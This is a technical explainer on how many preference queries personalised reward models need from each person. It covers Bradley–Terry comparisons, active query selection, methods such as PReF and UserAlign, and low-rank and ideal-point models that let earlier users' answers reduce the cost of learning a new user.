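# Learning individual preferences: how many queries each person costs as more are asked, and how models are tested on new people

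## What is being learned, and what is being counted?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. Film recommenders and chatbots rely on it because most people find it easier to pick the better of two options than to write down a rule for what makes an option good. Developers have usually tried to learn one set of preferences for everybody. Learning each person's preferences separately is harder, and the main resource it uses is that person's time.

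Suppose an assistant has asked 1,000 people to choose between pairs of replies, 45 pairs each, and person 1,001 arrives. How many questions does that person have to answer before the assistant can predict which replies they will like? The answer would be none if everybody had the same tastes. If people's tastes had nothing in common, the 45,000 earlier answers would be useless, and person 1,001 would have to answer as many questions as person 1. Real people's tastes overlap partly, and the amount of overlap determines whether a personalised system needs fewer questions per person as it grows.

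### Principals, queries and rewards

A *principal* is a person whose preferences a system should follow. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, 2020) studied a single agent that acts for N human principals at once, and pointed out that it cannot match all of them perfectly when their preferences differ. A chatbot has an easier task because it can give different people different replies, but it has to know what each person wants.

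It finds out through *preference queries*, each of which is one question to a principal, normally a choice between two options. For a chatbot, the options are two replies to the same prompt. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *PerSPL* that the person has to inspect and compare the replies each time, so even regular users leave only short histories. The standard model treats every answer as a win for one side and has no option for indecision. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models people who hold several strong priorities at once and cannot always decide, and its findings suggest that letting them report indecision could considerably reduce the number of queries.

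What the system learns from the answers is a *reward model*, a function that scores options so that preferred ones score higher. Nobody observes these scores directly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are a person's rewards for options a and b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Say a person's reward is 2 for a short reply and 1 for a long one. The difference is 1, so the person picks the short reply with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, and the long one about 27 times in 100. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 0.95. A difference of 0 makes the choice a coin toss. (Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works with a more general model in which the person picks from a list of any length,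 and Bradley–Terry is the case of a list of two.)

To fit a reward model, a developer adjusts it until the recorded answers become as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In the example above, a model with the correct rewards has a penalty of 0.31 when the person picks the short reply and 1.31 when they pick the long one. Even this model mispredicts 27% of the person's choices on that pair, so no number of queries will bring accuracy to 100% when two replies have similar rewards.

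Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between two replies. Xu and colleagues give the example of one prompt whose two replies score 101 and 100 and another whose replies score 1 and 0. The probabilities are identical for the two prompts. Pairwise answers therefore show how a person ranks replies to the same prompt, but not how a reply to one prompt compares with a reply to another.

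### Why one reward model fails some people

The common practice is to pool everyone's answers and fit a *global reward model*, which does not adapt to the individual. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with this approach using a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can either always give the majority's reply, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or give each reply as often as people prefer it, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

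Asking more people would make the 51% estimate more precise, but the system would still disappoint nearly half its users. It can satisfy everyone by learning which side each person is on before it replies, but this takes at least one query per person.

Pooled data also don't show whether people disagree strongly or are all nearly indifferent. A Bradley–Terry model that fits a 51/49 split exactly has a reward difference of ln(0.51/0.49), about 0.04, in either case. Trained reward models may do worse, because they may not even predict the near-tie that would warn of possible disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar gaps between the two replies whether or not annotators disagreed, even after training on every annotator's labels.

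In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the identity of the person answering. They prove that fitting Bradley–Terry to pooled answers with hidden context ranks options by *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats the others. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has customers mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

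Some invented numbers show why that is a bad result. Suppose 80% of customers gain 1 unit of benefit from the other content and nothing from the grant information, while the remaining 20% gain 10 units from the grant information and nothing from the other content. The average benefit is 2 for the grant information and 0.8 for the other content. But if everyone picks what benefits them more, the other content wins 80% of the comparisons and the fitted model ranks it first, because the answers record which option each person preferred but not by how much. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws the same lesson for chatbots in general and warns that averaging can erase rare but important preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a pooled model serves an "average user" who may not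 exist.

A personalised model is not always better. Barreto and colleagues show that where people agree, a model that ignores identity is often the better choice, because a personalised model is more flexible and may need more data to reach the same accuracy. Kang describes the empirical evidence for personalisation as mixed, with some studies finding that global models match or beat personalised ones.

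### Three ways of counting

"More data" can mean more answers from each person, more people, or more contexts (kinds of task or situation). Each of these quantities is an *elicitation count*. Below, N is the number of people a system has already asked, n is the number of answers from each of them, and s is the number of answers from a new person.

Experiments divide these up in very different ways. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested one method on three datasets. In PersonalLLM, simulated people choose between chatbot replies. In Reddit TLDR, real workers compare summaries of Reddit posts, and in PRISM, real participants from 75 countries judge live conversations with chatbots.

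| Dataset | People asked (N) | Answers from each (n) | Answers in all | Answers from each new person (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 45 | 45,000 | 9 |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 | 100 or 150 | 2,000 or 3,000 | 50 |
| PRISM | 643 | about 3.8 | about 2,500 | about 3.9 |

The Reddit and PRISM experiments used roughly the same total number of answers, but one took them from 20 people and the other from 643, so the total is of little use without the number of people.

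Collecting answers from more people cannot always make up for having too few from each person. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) consider a leaderboard meant to rank chatbots by their average reward across people. Building on a result of Gölz and colleagues, they explain that if each person gives only one answer, the correct ranking can be impossible to recover however many people vote. The January 2024 data from LM Arena, a public voting site, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

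For example, suppose 70% of people have a reward difference of 1 in favour of chatbot a, and 30% have a difference of 3 in favour of chatbot b. On average b is ahead by 0.2, yet a wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 53%, of the votes. The result would be the same 53% if everybody preferred a by 0.10. One vote per person cannot distinguish these populations, but a second vote can, because a person's two votes agree about 70% of the time in the divided population and about 50% in the uniform one. (This optimistically assumes that people vote afresh the second time rather than remembering their first vote.) This example concerns a population average rather than any individual's taste, but in both cases a second answer from the same person holds information that a stranger's answer does not.

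Contexts need to be counted separately because a person's preferences change with the situation. Gârbacea observes that the same user may want different replies when idly exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. A person's answers to fifty questions about code may therefore be of little use in predicting how they want to hear about a medical diagnosis. *Cross-context transfer* means using a person's answers in one kind of situation to predict their preferences in another, and researchers disagree about how much transfer to assume. Aiyer and Shao assume none. They treat each pairing of a user and a task as a separate context and don't restrict how one person's rewards in different tasks relate.

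### Query cost

The *query cost* of a person is the number of answers the system needs from them to reach a stated accuracy on their other choices. It depends on which accuracy is chosen. *P-GenRM* (2026), which describes a personalised reward model, reports accuracies of 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% on data from Chatbot Arena (the same voting site) with one, two, three and four preference pairs per user. Reaching 60% therefore took two answers and reaching 70% took three. The number needed for 75% is unknown, because the model did not reach it with up to four.

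Someone deciding whether to ask another question needs to know how much that question would add, and the average gain per answer doesn't show this. In the same figures, four answers raised accuracy 22.5 points above the 50% expected from guessing, an average of 5.6 points per answer, but the fourth answer added nothing. The second answer also appears to have added less than the third (4.8 points against 8.1), though each score has a spread of about two points, so that ordering could be noise.

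An average across people can mislead even more, because it can fall while the number of questions needed for better accuracy rises. In the earlier example, 1,000 people gave 45 answers each. If 1,000 newcomers then answer 9 questions each, the average over all 2,000 people is 27. If the developer then wants higher accuracy and asks the next 1,000 newcomers 18 questions each, that is twice as many as the previous group answered. The average still drops to 24, because the first group's 45,000 answers are now spread over 3,000 people instead of 2,000.

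A fall in s as N rises, with accuracy held fixed, would therefore be evidence that earlier people's answers help later ones, but a fall in the average would not.

Most of the query counts in the published experiments are budgets that the experimenters picked in advance or took from what the dataset offered. Bose and colleagues gave each new person between about 4 and 50 queries, and Barreto and colleagues found that their model adapted well to simulated newcomers with 30. A budget equals s only if someone has checked that fewer answers would not have been enough.

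### People already asked and people never asked

Predicting new choices by one of the original 1,000 people is a different task from predicting the choices of person 1,001. For someone already in the data, the system could learn both the *shared parameters*, which come from everybody's answers, and that person's *personal weights*, a few numbers that adjust the model to them. For a newcomer, it has only the shared parameters. How much these help depends on what people have in common. Many methods assume *low rank*, meaning that each person's reward function is a different mixture of the same few reward functions.

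In *Collaborative Filtering*, a thesis on recommender systems, Marlin (2004) named the two abilities *weak generalisation* (other items, same people) and *strong generalisation* (entirely new people). He complained that the literature had overlooked strong generalisation. Some methods of the time could not handle a new person at all. Barreto and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms intra-user and inter-user generalisation.

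Recent papers divide users into "seen" and "unseen", terms that can mislead because the system has a few answers from each unseen user before the test. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines unseen users as people who were absent from training but who supply a few examples afterwards. Those examples are the *support set*, and its size is s. The test then uses the same person's other answers. A *held-out person* is therefore someone who contributed nothing to the shared parameters but has answered a few questions before the test.

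New users are common in working systems. In *Where Do We Go From Here?*, Schnabel (2022) examined five public recommender datasets and found that new users appeared on at least 93% of days in each. Yet Schnabel writes that the overwhelming majority of recommender systems are tested on the same users who supplied the training data.

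## How fast does accuracy grow with more answers from one person?

Suppose a system has only one user, so nobody else's answers can help. The usual theory describes every option by D numbers, such as a reply's length and formality, and assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(a) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_D a_D.

The system knows the description a₁, …, a_D of each option and has to learn the D coefficients w. Each answer gives noisy evidence about one combination of the coefficients, the reward difference between the two options. If the system asks only about pairs that differ only in length, it learns nothing about formality. With fewer than D comparisons, some change to the coefficients would always leave the reward difference of every pair in the questionnaire unchanged, so the answers can't rule it out. The system therefore needs on the order of D comparisons to learn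 all the coefficients.

### Why halving the error takes four times as many answers

Beyond that point, accuracy improves because random errors partly cancel. The person in the earlier example picks a short reply over a long one 73% of the time because the reward difference is 1. If the system estimates that difference from n answers about equivalent pairs, the estimate's standard error is 1/√(0.197n), which is 0.45 after 25 answers, 0.23 after 100 and 0.11 after 400.

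With D coefficients, the error bound again shrinks as 1/√n. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that under Bradley–Terry, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times √((D + ln(1/δ))/n). They weight the error by how much the options in the questions varied, so the bound is weak for a feature that hardly varied.

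The number of answers needed also depends on how consistently the person answers. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) studies random questions and defines the error ε as the distance between the true and estimated coefficients, with both sets scaled to length 1. If the person's answers are noisy, any estimation method needs on the order of D/ε² answers. If the answers are almost free of noise, on the order of D/ε are enough, so halving the error takes only twice as many.

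The table shows this calculation for D = 10. The theory omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

| Error ε | Random pairs put in the wrong order | Answers if noisy (D/ε²) | Answers if noise-free (D/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.8% | 63 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 6.4% | 250 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 1,000 | 100 |

For the noisy person, reducing the error from 12.8% to 6.4% takes about 29 answers per percentage point, and reducing it from 6.4% to 3.2% takes about 234. Each halving needs roughly eight times as many answers per point as the one before, because it takes four times as many answers in total and gains half as many points.

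These results assume that each comparison uses newly drawn options, but real systems reuse options, and comparisons that share an option are not independent. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) shows that a constant times D·M·log³M/ε² random comparisons among M options are sufficient if M is large enough. The dependence on D and ε is the same as before. The extra factor of M may be larger than necessary, since the result covers only one simple estimator and has no matching lower bound.

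In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the answers of a single simulated user. The model needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance, which is more than most real people would answer.

### Choosing the questions

Random questions are wasteful because after a while the system could have predicted most of the answers. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how much a system can save by skipping those. In their model the M options are points in a D-dimensional space, the person is another point, and the person prefers whichever option is nearer. (Too much of a feature can then be as bad as too little, though the weighted sum above is a special case.)

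A flat boundary lies halfway between any two options (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the person's answer shows which side they are on. Together, the boundaries cut the space into cells. Everybody inside one cell ranks the options identically, so the system has to find a person's cell to learn their ranking.

With 100 options in two dimensions, there are 4,950 pairs and about 12 million cells. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidate cells, so finding the right one takes at least 24 answers. Without this geometry, all 100! rankings would be possible, and the minimum would be 525 answers. In general, for M options in D dimensions, the minimum is about 2D log₂M, which grows very slowly with the number of options.

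Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm gets close to this. It adds the options one at a time in random order and checks the boundary between the new option and each earlier one. It asks a question only if the boundary crosses the cell that contains the person, because otherwise the earlier answers already imply which option they prefer. Once it has ranked k options, the cell is usually so small that the chance of a given boundary crossing it is on the order of D/k². There are k boundaries, so the new option needs about D/k questions. Summing this over M options gives about D log M. In simulations with 100 options and error-free answers, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum. The D log M figure is an average over all possible rankings, and some arrangements need at least M − 1 questions even in two dimensions.

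Choosing questions at random does far worse. To be certain of the cell, the system must ask about every boundary that encloses it, and there are at least D. In the two-dimensional example, a random half of the 4,950 pairs includes two particular boundaries only about 25% of the time. Raising the chance of including both to 90% takes about 4,700 questions.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because an exact ranking has to settle every near-tie and few applications need that. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) shows that noise-free answers to about D/ε random comparisons are enough to place a person within a distance ε of their true position, and that no set of questions fixed in advance does much better. Choosing each question based on earlier answers still helps. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) shows that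 the best possible method halves the error with every D further answers. In the table's terms, reaching errors of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would take about 13, 23 and 33 answers instead of 25, 50 and 100.

### What noisy answers do to the saving

All of these savings assume that people never contradict their own preferences. If each answer is wrong with probability p, Jamieson and Nowak ask each question several times and take the majority answer, which raises the total to about D log²M/(1 − 2p)² questions. Dividing by (1 − 2p)² multiplies the number of questions by 1.2 when p is 5%, by 4.7 when it is 27% and by 100 when it is 45%. Close calls, where errors are more likely, therefore need many more repetitions. The algorithm tends to ask about close calls because a boundary that crosses a small cell around the person passes close to them.

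Repeating a question also fails if the person makes the same mistake every time. In that case, Jamieson and Nowak compare a and b indirectly, by asking how each compares with other options that may lie between them, but this guarantees only an approximate ranking. They tested the method on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. With the sounds placed on a two-dimensional map, the method needed 14.5% of the possible pairs, or about 700 questions, which is far more than 24. It put 31% of pairs in the wrong order, but the map alone got 23% wrong, so most of the error came from the map.

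Later methods account for noise in people's answers when choosing questions. Two questions can each have a 50% predicted chance of either answer but yield very different amounts of information. For one question, the system might assign equal probability to a strong preference for a and a strong preference for b (95% against 5%). For the other, it might assign equal probability to a slight lean either way (55–45 or 45–55). The first answer would provide about 0.71 bits of information and the second about 0.007. A rule that picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, which *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) lists as uncertainty sampling, would rate the two equally. Selecting by information gain would favor the first. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) also warns that options placed too close together can produce ambiguous answers.

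Canal and colleagues tested approximations to information gain on a map of 10,000 foods, with simulated people. Across 80 questions, their methods located people more accurately than random questions did, while Jamieson and Nowak's selection did worse than random. The comparison between Jamieson and Nowak's selection and random questions isn't entirely fair, because only the random baseline used a noise model to interpret the answers. Noise also weakens the theoretical guarantee, because it adds a term to Canal and colleagues' upper limit on the number of questions. That term grows with one over the squared error, as the number of questions does when they are chosen at random.

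### PReF

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, applies adaptive questioning to chatbots. It starts from K reward functions learned from other people's answers (K is 6 or 8 in their experiments), so it has to learn only K weights for each new person.

PReF first asks the person to choose between a random pair of replies. After each answer, it refits the person's weights by logistic regression, with a small penalty on large values, and updates a tally of the evidence about every combination of weights. If the two replies differ by 1 along a combination, the question adds p(1 − p) to that combination's tally, where p is the predicted probability that the person picks a given reply. This amount is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to pick either reply and almost zero when the choice is nearly certain. The remaining uncertainty about a combination is inversely proportional to the square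 root of its tally, so PReF finds the combination with the smallest tally, has a language model generate two replies that differ along it, and asks the person to choose between them.

Suppose there are two weights, one for brevity and one for formality, and the person has answered four questions about brevity and none about formality. If every answer adds 0.25 and the penalty counts as 0.02, the tallies are 1.02 and 0.02, and the uncertainties are 0.99 and 7.1. PReF therefore asks about formality. One answer cuts that uncertainty to 1.9, and four cut it to 0.99. Halving it again would take a total of about 16 answers about formality. Even with well-chosen questions, once the system has covered every weight, uncertainty falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

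The tally relies on an approximation around the current estimate of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics, notes that nobody has fully studied how accurate such approximations are when the reward model is a deep network. PReF reduces the risk of a poor approximation by keeping the shared functions fixed while a new person answers questions.

Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that 10 to 20 questions are enough. Part of their evidence comes from a test of their method, PReF, on 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a taste for concise or formal replies. PReF scored 77% after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. The last gain, two points for ten more answers, is about the size of the margin of error. The text describes the score as how well the model separates preferred from rejected replies, but the table's caption calls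 it a win rate. In a separate comparison, 15 chosen questions did as well as more than 40 random ones.

They also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw 30 pairs of replies and chose between the two in each pair. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to learn the person's weights, and the other 15 compared a personalised reply with GPT-4o's ordinary one. The personalised reply won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some people chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

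This shows that asking 15 questions can be useful to real people, but the number was fixed in advance, without measuring how many questions were needed. The volunteers also saw no replies personalised for somebody else. Every personalised reply was a revision of the ordinary one, so some of the wins may come from the revision itself rather than the personalisation.

### UserAlign

UserAlign has a narrower aim, which is to find the reply that a person likes best for one particular request. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, generate a pool of 20 replies to the request and describe each by 64 numbers from a standard text-embedding model. Then they repeat these steps:

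1. Fit the person's coefficients to the answers so far.
2. Work out which other coefficients remain plausible, and discard any that contradict even one answer.
3. Take the reply that scores best under the fitted coefficients as the current favourite.
4. Find the challenger that could beat the favourite by the widest margin under any plausible coefficients.
5. Stop if that margin is below a set threshold. Otherwise ask the person to choose between the favourite and the challenger.

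The method is fast mostly because step 2 treats every answer as error-free. When Pădurean and colleagues allowed for noise, the method had not finished by their cap of 199 questions, and its win rate had reached only 72.5%.

That figure and those in the next table come from their largest test, which used 100 questions from the Domain Specific Preference dataset, with three user descriptions for each. GPT-4o-mini simulated the users. The win rate is how often the simulated user preferred the final reply to GPT-4o's default one. Each row in the table uses a different stopping threshold.

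| Average questions asked | Win rate | Questions per extra point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.7% | – |
| 1 | 65.3% | 0.07 |
| 5.0 | 84.8% | 0.2 |
| 11.5 | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| 20.6 | 96.0% | 1.9 |

Gaining a percentage point takes about nine times as many questions at the end as it does between the first and fifth questions, partly because there are fewer points left to gain. A method that already knew the user's tastes scored 99.3%, and from the fifth question onwards UserAlign halved its distance from that score roughly every seven questions. The theory allows this steady halving for chosen questions and consistent answers, although win rate is not the same as the error in the theorems.

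With random pairs, the win rate was 75.3% after 5 questions and 81.6% after 20. It reached 84.9% only after 150 questions, while UserAlign almost reached that rate with 5. Much of this gap arises because the goal is to find the best reply. Random pairs spend most questions on replies that will never win, while UserAlign always tests the current favourite. A plain knockout contest also tests the current favourite, and if the user were consistent, it would find the best of 20 replies in 19 questions without any embedding. UserAlign took 21 at its strictest setting. UserAlign's advantage therefore lies in the first few questions and in large pools. With 1,000 replies to food questions, where a knockout would need 999 comparisons, UserAlign reached 96.7% after 20.

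Pădurean and colleagues also ran a test with 960 people recruited online, some playing a persona and some following their own tastes. On food questions, those following their own tastes preferred UserAlign's final reply to the default 79.2% of the time after 5 questions and 85.8% after 10. With random pairs, the figures were 73.3% and 76.7%. For images, the figures were 79.8% after 10 questions and 82.4% after 20, compared with 78.3% and 79.2% with random pairs. Each percentage has a standard error of three to four points, so the advantage on images could be due to chance. Real people gained from the questions, but less than GPT-4o-mini's characters did.

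*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) points out that UserAlign's comparisons apply only to the current request. Someone who makes ten requests and answers five questions for each has answered 50 questions, whereas the weights PReF learns from 15 answers carry over to later prompts.

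## When do earlier people's answers lower the cost of learning a new person?

Learning one person's coefficients from scratch takes on the order of D answers, and D is large for language models. Bose and colleagues describe each reply by 4,096 numbers, taken from the layer just before the output of an existing reward model, so each new person would have to give thousands of answers. Earlier people's answers can reduce how many are needed only if those people's coefficients help predict the new person's.

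### The low-rank model

The usual way to connect people is to assume that all their reward functions are mixtures of the same K functions. If R₁, …, R_K are the shared functions, person i's reward for option a is

rᵢ(a) = wᵢ₁R₁(a) + wᵢ₂R₂(a) + … + wᵢ_K R_K(a).

Each shared function is a weighted sum of the D numbers that describe the option. Only the K personal weights w differ between people.

Suppose two shared functions score replies, one for brevity and one for warmth. Reply a scores 3 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and reply b scores 1 and 4. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has rewards of 2.4 for reply a and 1.6 for reply b, and so picks reply a 69% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has rewards of 0.9 and 3.1, and picks reply a only 10% of the time. The system can describe both people with the same two functions, even though they disagree about the replies.

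Sharing functions across people reduces the number of parameters to learn. Separate models for 1,000 people would need 4,096,000 coefficients. The K = 5 shared functions need 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 coefficients, and the 1,000 people need 5 weights each, for a total of 25,480 parameters. Each new person adds 5 weights.

Learned functions are rarely as easy to name as "brevity". If the weights can take any values, a developer could replace the K functions with K different mixtures of them, adjust everybody's weights to match, and get the same predictions. The data therefore determine which reward functions can be built from the shared ones, but not the shared ones themselves. A shared function can also mix what everybody likes with what people disagree about. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) starts from the same model and separates the two. Kang counts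 reward factorisation (the approach behind PReF), mixture models and ideal-point models among the methods with this kind of structure.

### Fitting the shared functions and the weights

Bose and colleagues fit their version, LoRe, in two stages. In the first, they choose the shared functions and all the earlier people's weights together to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. They average the penalty over each person's answers before adding up the people, so someone who gave 100 answers counts no more than someone who gave 10. Each person's weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. In the second stage, they keep the shared functions fixed and fit only the new person's weights to that person's support set, using the same penalty.

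The joint stage is harder than fitting one person because the model multiplies two sets of unknowns, the shared part and each person's weights. *Preference Completion* (Park, Neeman and colleagues, 2015) alternates between fitting the two. It holds the shared part fixed and solves for each person's weights as a small separate problem, which allows everyone's weights to be fitted in parallel. It then holds the weights fixed and refits the shared part to everyone's answers, repeating both steps until the fit stops improving.

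This procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best one. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) offers some reassurance. It studies a related problem in which the responses are numbers instead of choices, and proves that every local optimum of a suitably penalised version of that problem is close to the true shared functions.

Once the shared functions are known, learning a new person is the one-person problem with K in place of D. To interpret an answer about replies a and b, the system needs only the K differences R₁(a) − R₁(b), …, R_K(a) − R_K(b). If the one-person problem required D/ε² noisy answers, the new person requires K/ε², which is about 800 times fewer when K = 5 and D = 4,096.

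"About K answers" therefore means that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to K. Determining five weights takes roughly five answers at minimum, and noise or a strict accuracy target can multiply that number many times. The calculation also assumes that the shared functions are known, but the system has to estimate them from earlier people's answers, so the total number of answers needed depends on how many that estimation takes.

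### A fixed list of options

Park and colleagues answered this question for a fixed list of M options, such as a catalogue of films. Their system has no descriptions of the films. It represents preferences as a table of scores, with one row for each of the N people and one column for each film, and each answer compares two scores in the same row. They assume the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same K rows.

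Such a table contains K weights for each person and K shared scores for each film, or K(N + M) unknowns in all. Dividing these equally among N people gives

K(1 + M/N) comparisons per person.

Park and colleagues prove that this number of comparisons is necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. One theorem gives a method that reaches a stated accuracy with about this many randomly chosen comparisons. Another shows that every method fails on some tables when given substantially fewer. For someone modelled alone, they put the number at about KM log M, which is thousands of comparisons for a catalogue of 1,000 films.

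The table below uses K = 5 and M = 1,000.

| People asked (N) | For the shared scores (KM/N) | For the person's own weights (K) | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Going from 100 people to 1,000 reduces the number of comparisons each person must answer by 45. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces it by another 4.5, and further growth can reduce it by at most 0.5. The number falls because more people share the work of learning about the films, and it levels off at K because nobody else can supply a person's own weights.

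A stricter accuracy target raises the number of comparisons needed throughout the table. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, as it does with one person, so the number per person would level off at 20 instead of 5.

The number of comparisons that Park and colleagues prove sufficient also includes a factor of log²(N + M), which is about 49, 58 and 87 in the three rows. This factor raises the figures to roughly 2,700, 580 and 480 comparisons per person, and at 100,000 people the figure goes back up to 670. That increase must be an artifact of the proof, because a developer with 100,000 people could split them into ten groups of 10,000 and need only about 480 each. Still, the proven guarantee stops improving at some point, and the number actually needed could lie anywhere between the bounds in the two theorems.

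These results measure the average error over people who are already in the table. They also require a fixed list of options, which a chatbot doesn't have. Bose and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts is the size of the model's vocabulary (at least 32,000 word fragments) raised to the power of the text's length, so no system could learn a separate score for each. If each reply is instead described by D numbers, the system learns KD shared coefficients rather than KM shared scores, and it can score a reply that nobody has seen before.

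### Ideal points and a shared sense of distance

People may share something weaker than a set of reward functions. Jamieson and Nowak used the *ideal-point model*, introduced by Clyde Coombs in 1950, in which each person prefers the options nearest to their own point. They assumed that the system already knew how to measure distance. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) have the system learn this too. They assume that people want different things but judge similarity in the same way, so the system can use one *metric* for everybody. The metric specifies how much each feature, and each pair of features, contributes to the distance between two options.

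A metric on D features has D(D + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, and each ideal point has D. Suppose, generously, that each answer revealed exactly how much nearer one option is than the other in squared distance. After a change of variables, every answer would be one linear equation, and the system would need at least as many equations as unknowns. The minimum is therefore

D + D(D + 1)/(2N) answers per person.

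With D = 50, the metric has 1,275 numbers, and one person alone would have to give 1,325 answers. The average falls to about 63 answers per person with 100 people and about 51 with 1,000. It never drops below 50, because other people's answers contain no information about where this person's ideal point is. Identifying the metric and everyone's ideal points also takes at least 1,326 options.

Real answers are noisy choices rather than exact measurements. For noisy choices, Canal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that implies about D + D²/N answers per person, ignoring constants and logarithms. As in the idealised case, a large group can split the roughly D² answers needed to learn the metric, but each new person still has to give about D answers.

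Their test on colour preferences shows when sharing a metric helps. Each of 48 people had compared every pair of 37 colours, and each colour was described by its lightness and its positions on a red-green scale and a blue-yellow scale. With fewer than about 20 pairs per person, a shared metric predicted people's other choices slightly better than a separate metric for each person. With more pairs, the separate metrics did better. A metric on three features has only six numbers, so one person can soon give enough answers to learn their own. After that, a shared metric mainly prevents the model from fitting real differences between people. With 50 features, few people would ever answer enough questions for a separate metric to do better.

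Canal and colleagues also consider a metric in which only q of the D directions matter. With enough people, the number of answers needed from each person falls to about q. Their proof requires the number of people, N, to be at least on the order of D², although they expect that D would be enough. To need well below D answers per person, the system therefore needs people's ideal points to share some structure, in addition to a shared metric.

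### Prototypes and the two PAL theorems

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that structure directly. It assumes that each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K *prototypes*, which are typical ideal points that the system learns from the pooled answers. If the ideal reply length is 100 words for one prototype and 300 for another, a person with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 150 words. The system then has to learn K weights for a new person instead of D coordinates.

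This is the low-rank model again, with closeness to each of the K prototypes as the K shared functions. Because the weights sum to 1, the squared distance from an option to the blended point equals the weighted average of its squared distances to the prototypes, minus an amount that is the same for every option. A 200-word reply has a squared distance of 2,500 from the blended ideal of 150 words, and a weighted average of 10,000 from the prototypes. For a 120-word reply, the figures are 900 and 8,400. The difference is 7,500 for both replies, so it doesn't affect which one the person prefers.

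Chen and colleagues prove one theorem for people already asked and another for new people. Both cover the case where the metric is a linear transformation of the options and bound the *excess error*, which is how much worse the fitted model does than the best model of the same kind.

For people already asked, the excess error on new pairs is at most of order

√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nn)).

The D² in this formula is for the metric, KD is for the coordinates of the K prototypes, and KN is for everybody's personal weights. The denominator is the total number of answers. To keep the error fixed, the number of answers from each person has to be proportional to

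K + (D² + KD)/N.

As the number of people N grows, each person has to answer fewer queries towards learning the metric and the prototypes, but the K term stays the same. The next table shows the total per person for D = 50 and K = 5. It leaves out the target error, constants and logarithms, so the entries are relative sizes, not actual numbers of questions. The last column gives the same quantity, D + D²/N, for Canal and colleagues' model, in which ideal points can be anywhere.

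| People asked (N) | Units per person with 5 prototypes | Units per person with unrestricted ideal points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280 | 300 |
| 100 | 32.5 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 7.75 | 52.5 |

With 10 people, the prototypes hardly reduce the number of queries per person, because almost all the queries go toward learning a metric, which both models have to do. With 1,000 people, learning the metric takes few queries per person, and the prototypes reduce the total per person to about a seventh.

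For a new person who gives s answers, the excess error is at most of order

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/s).

The part with N is the error that comes from an imperfect metric and prototypes, and it shrinks only when more people are asked. The part with s is the error in the newcomer's own weights, which only more answers from the newcomer can reduce. The number of answers from each earlier person, n, doesn't appear in either part.

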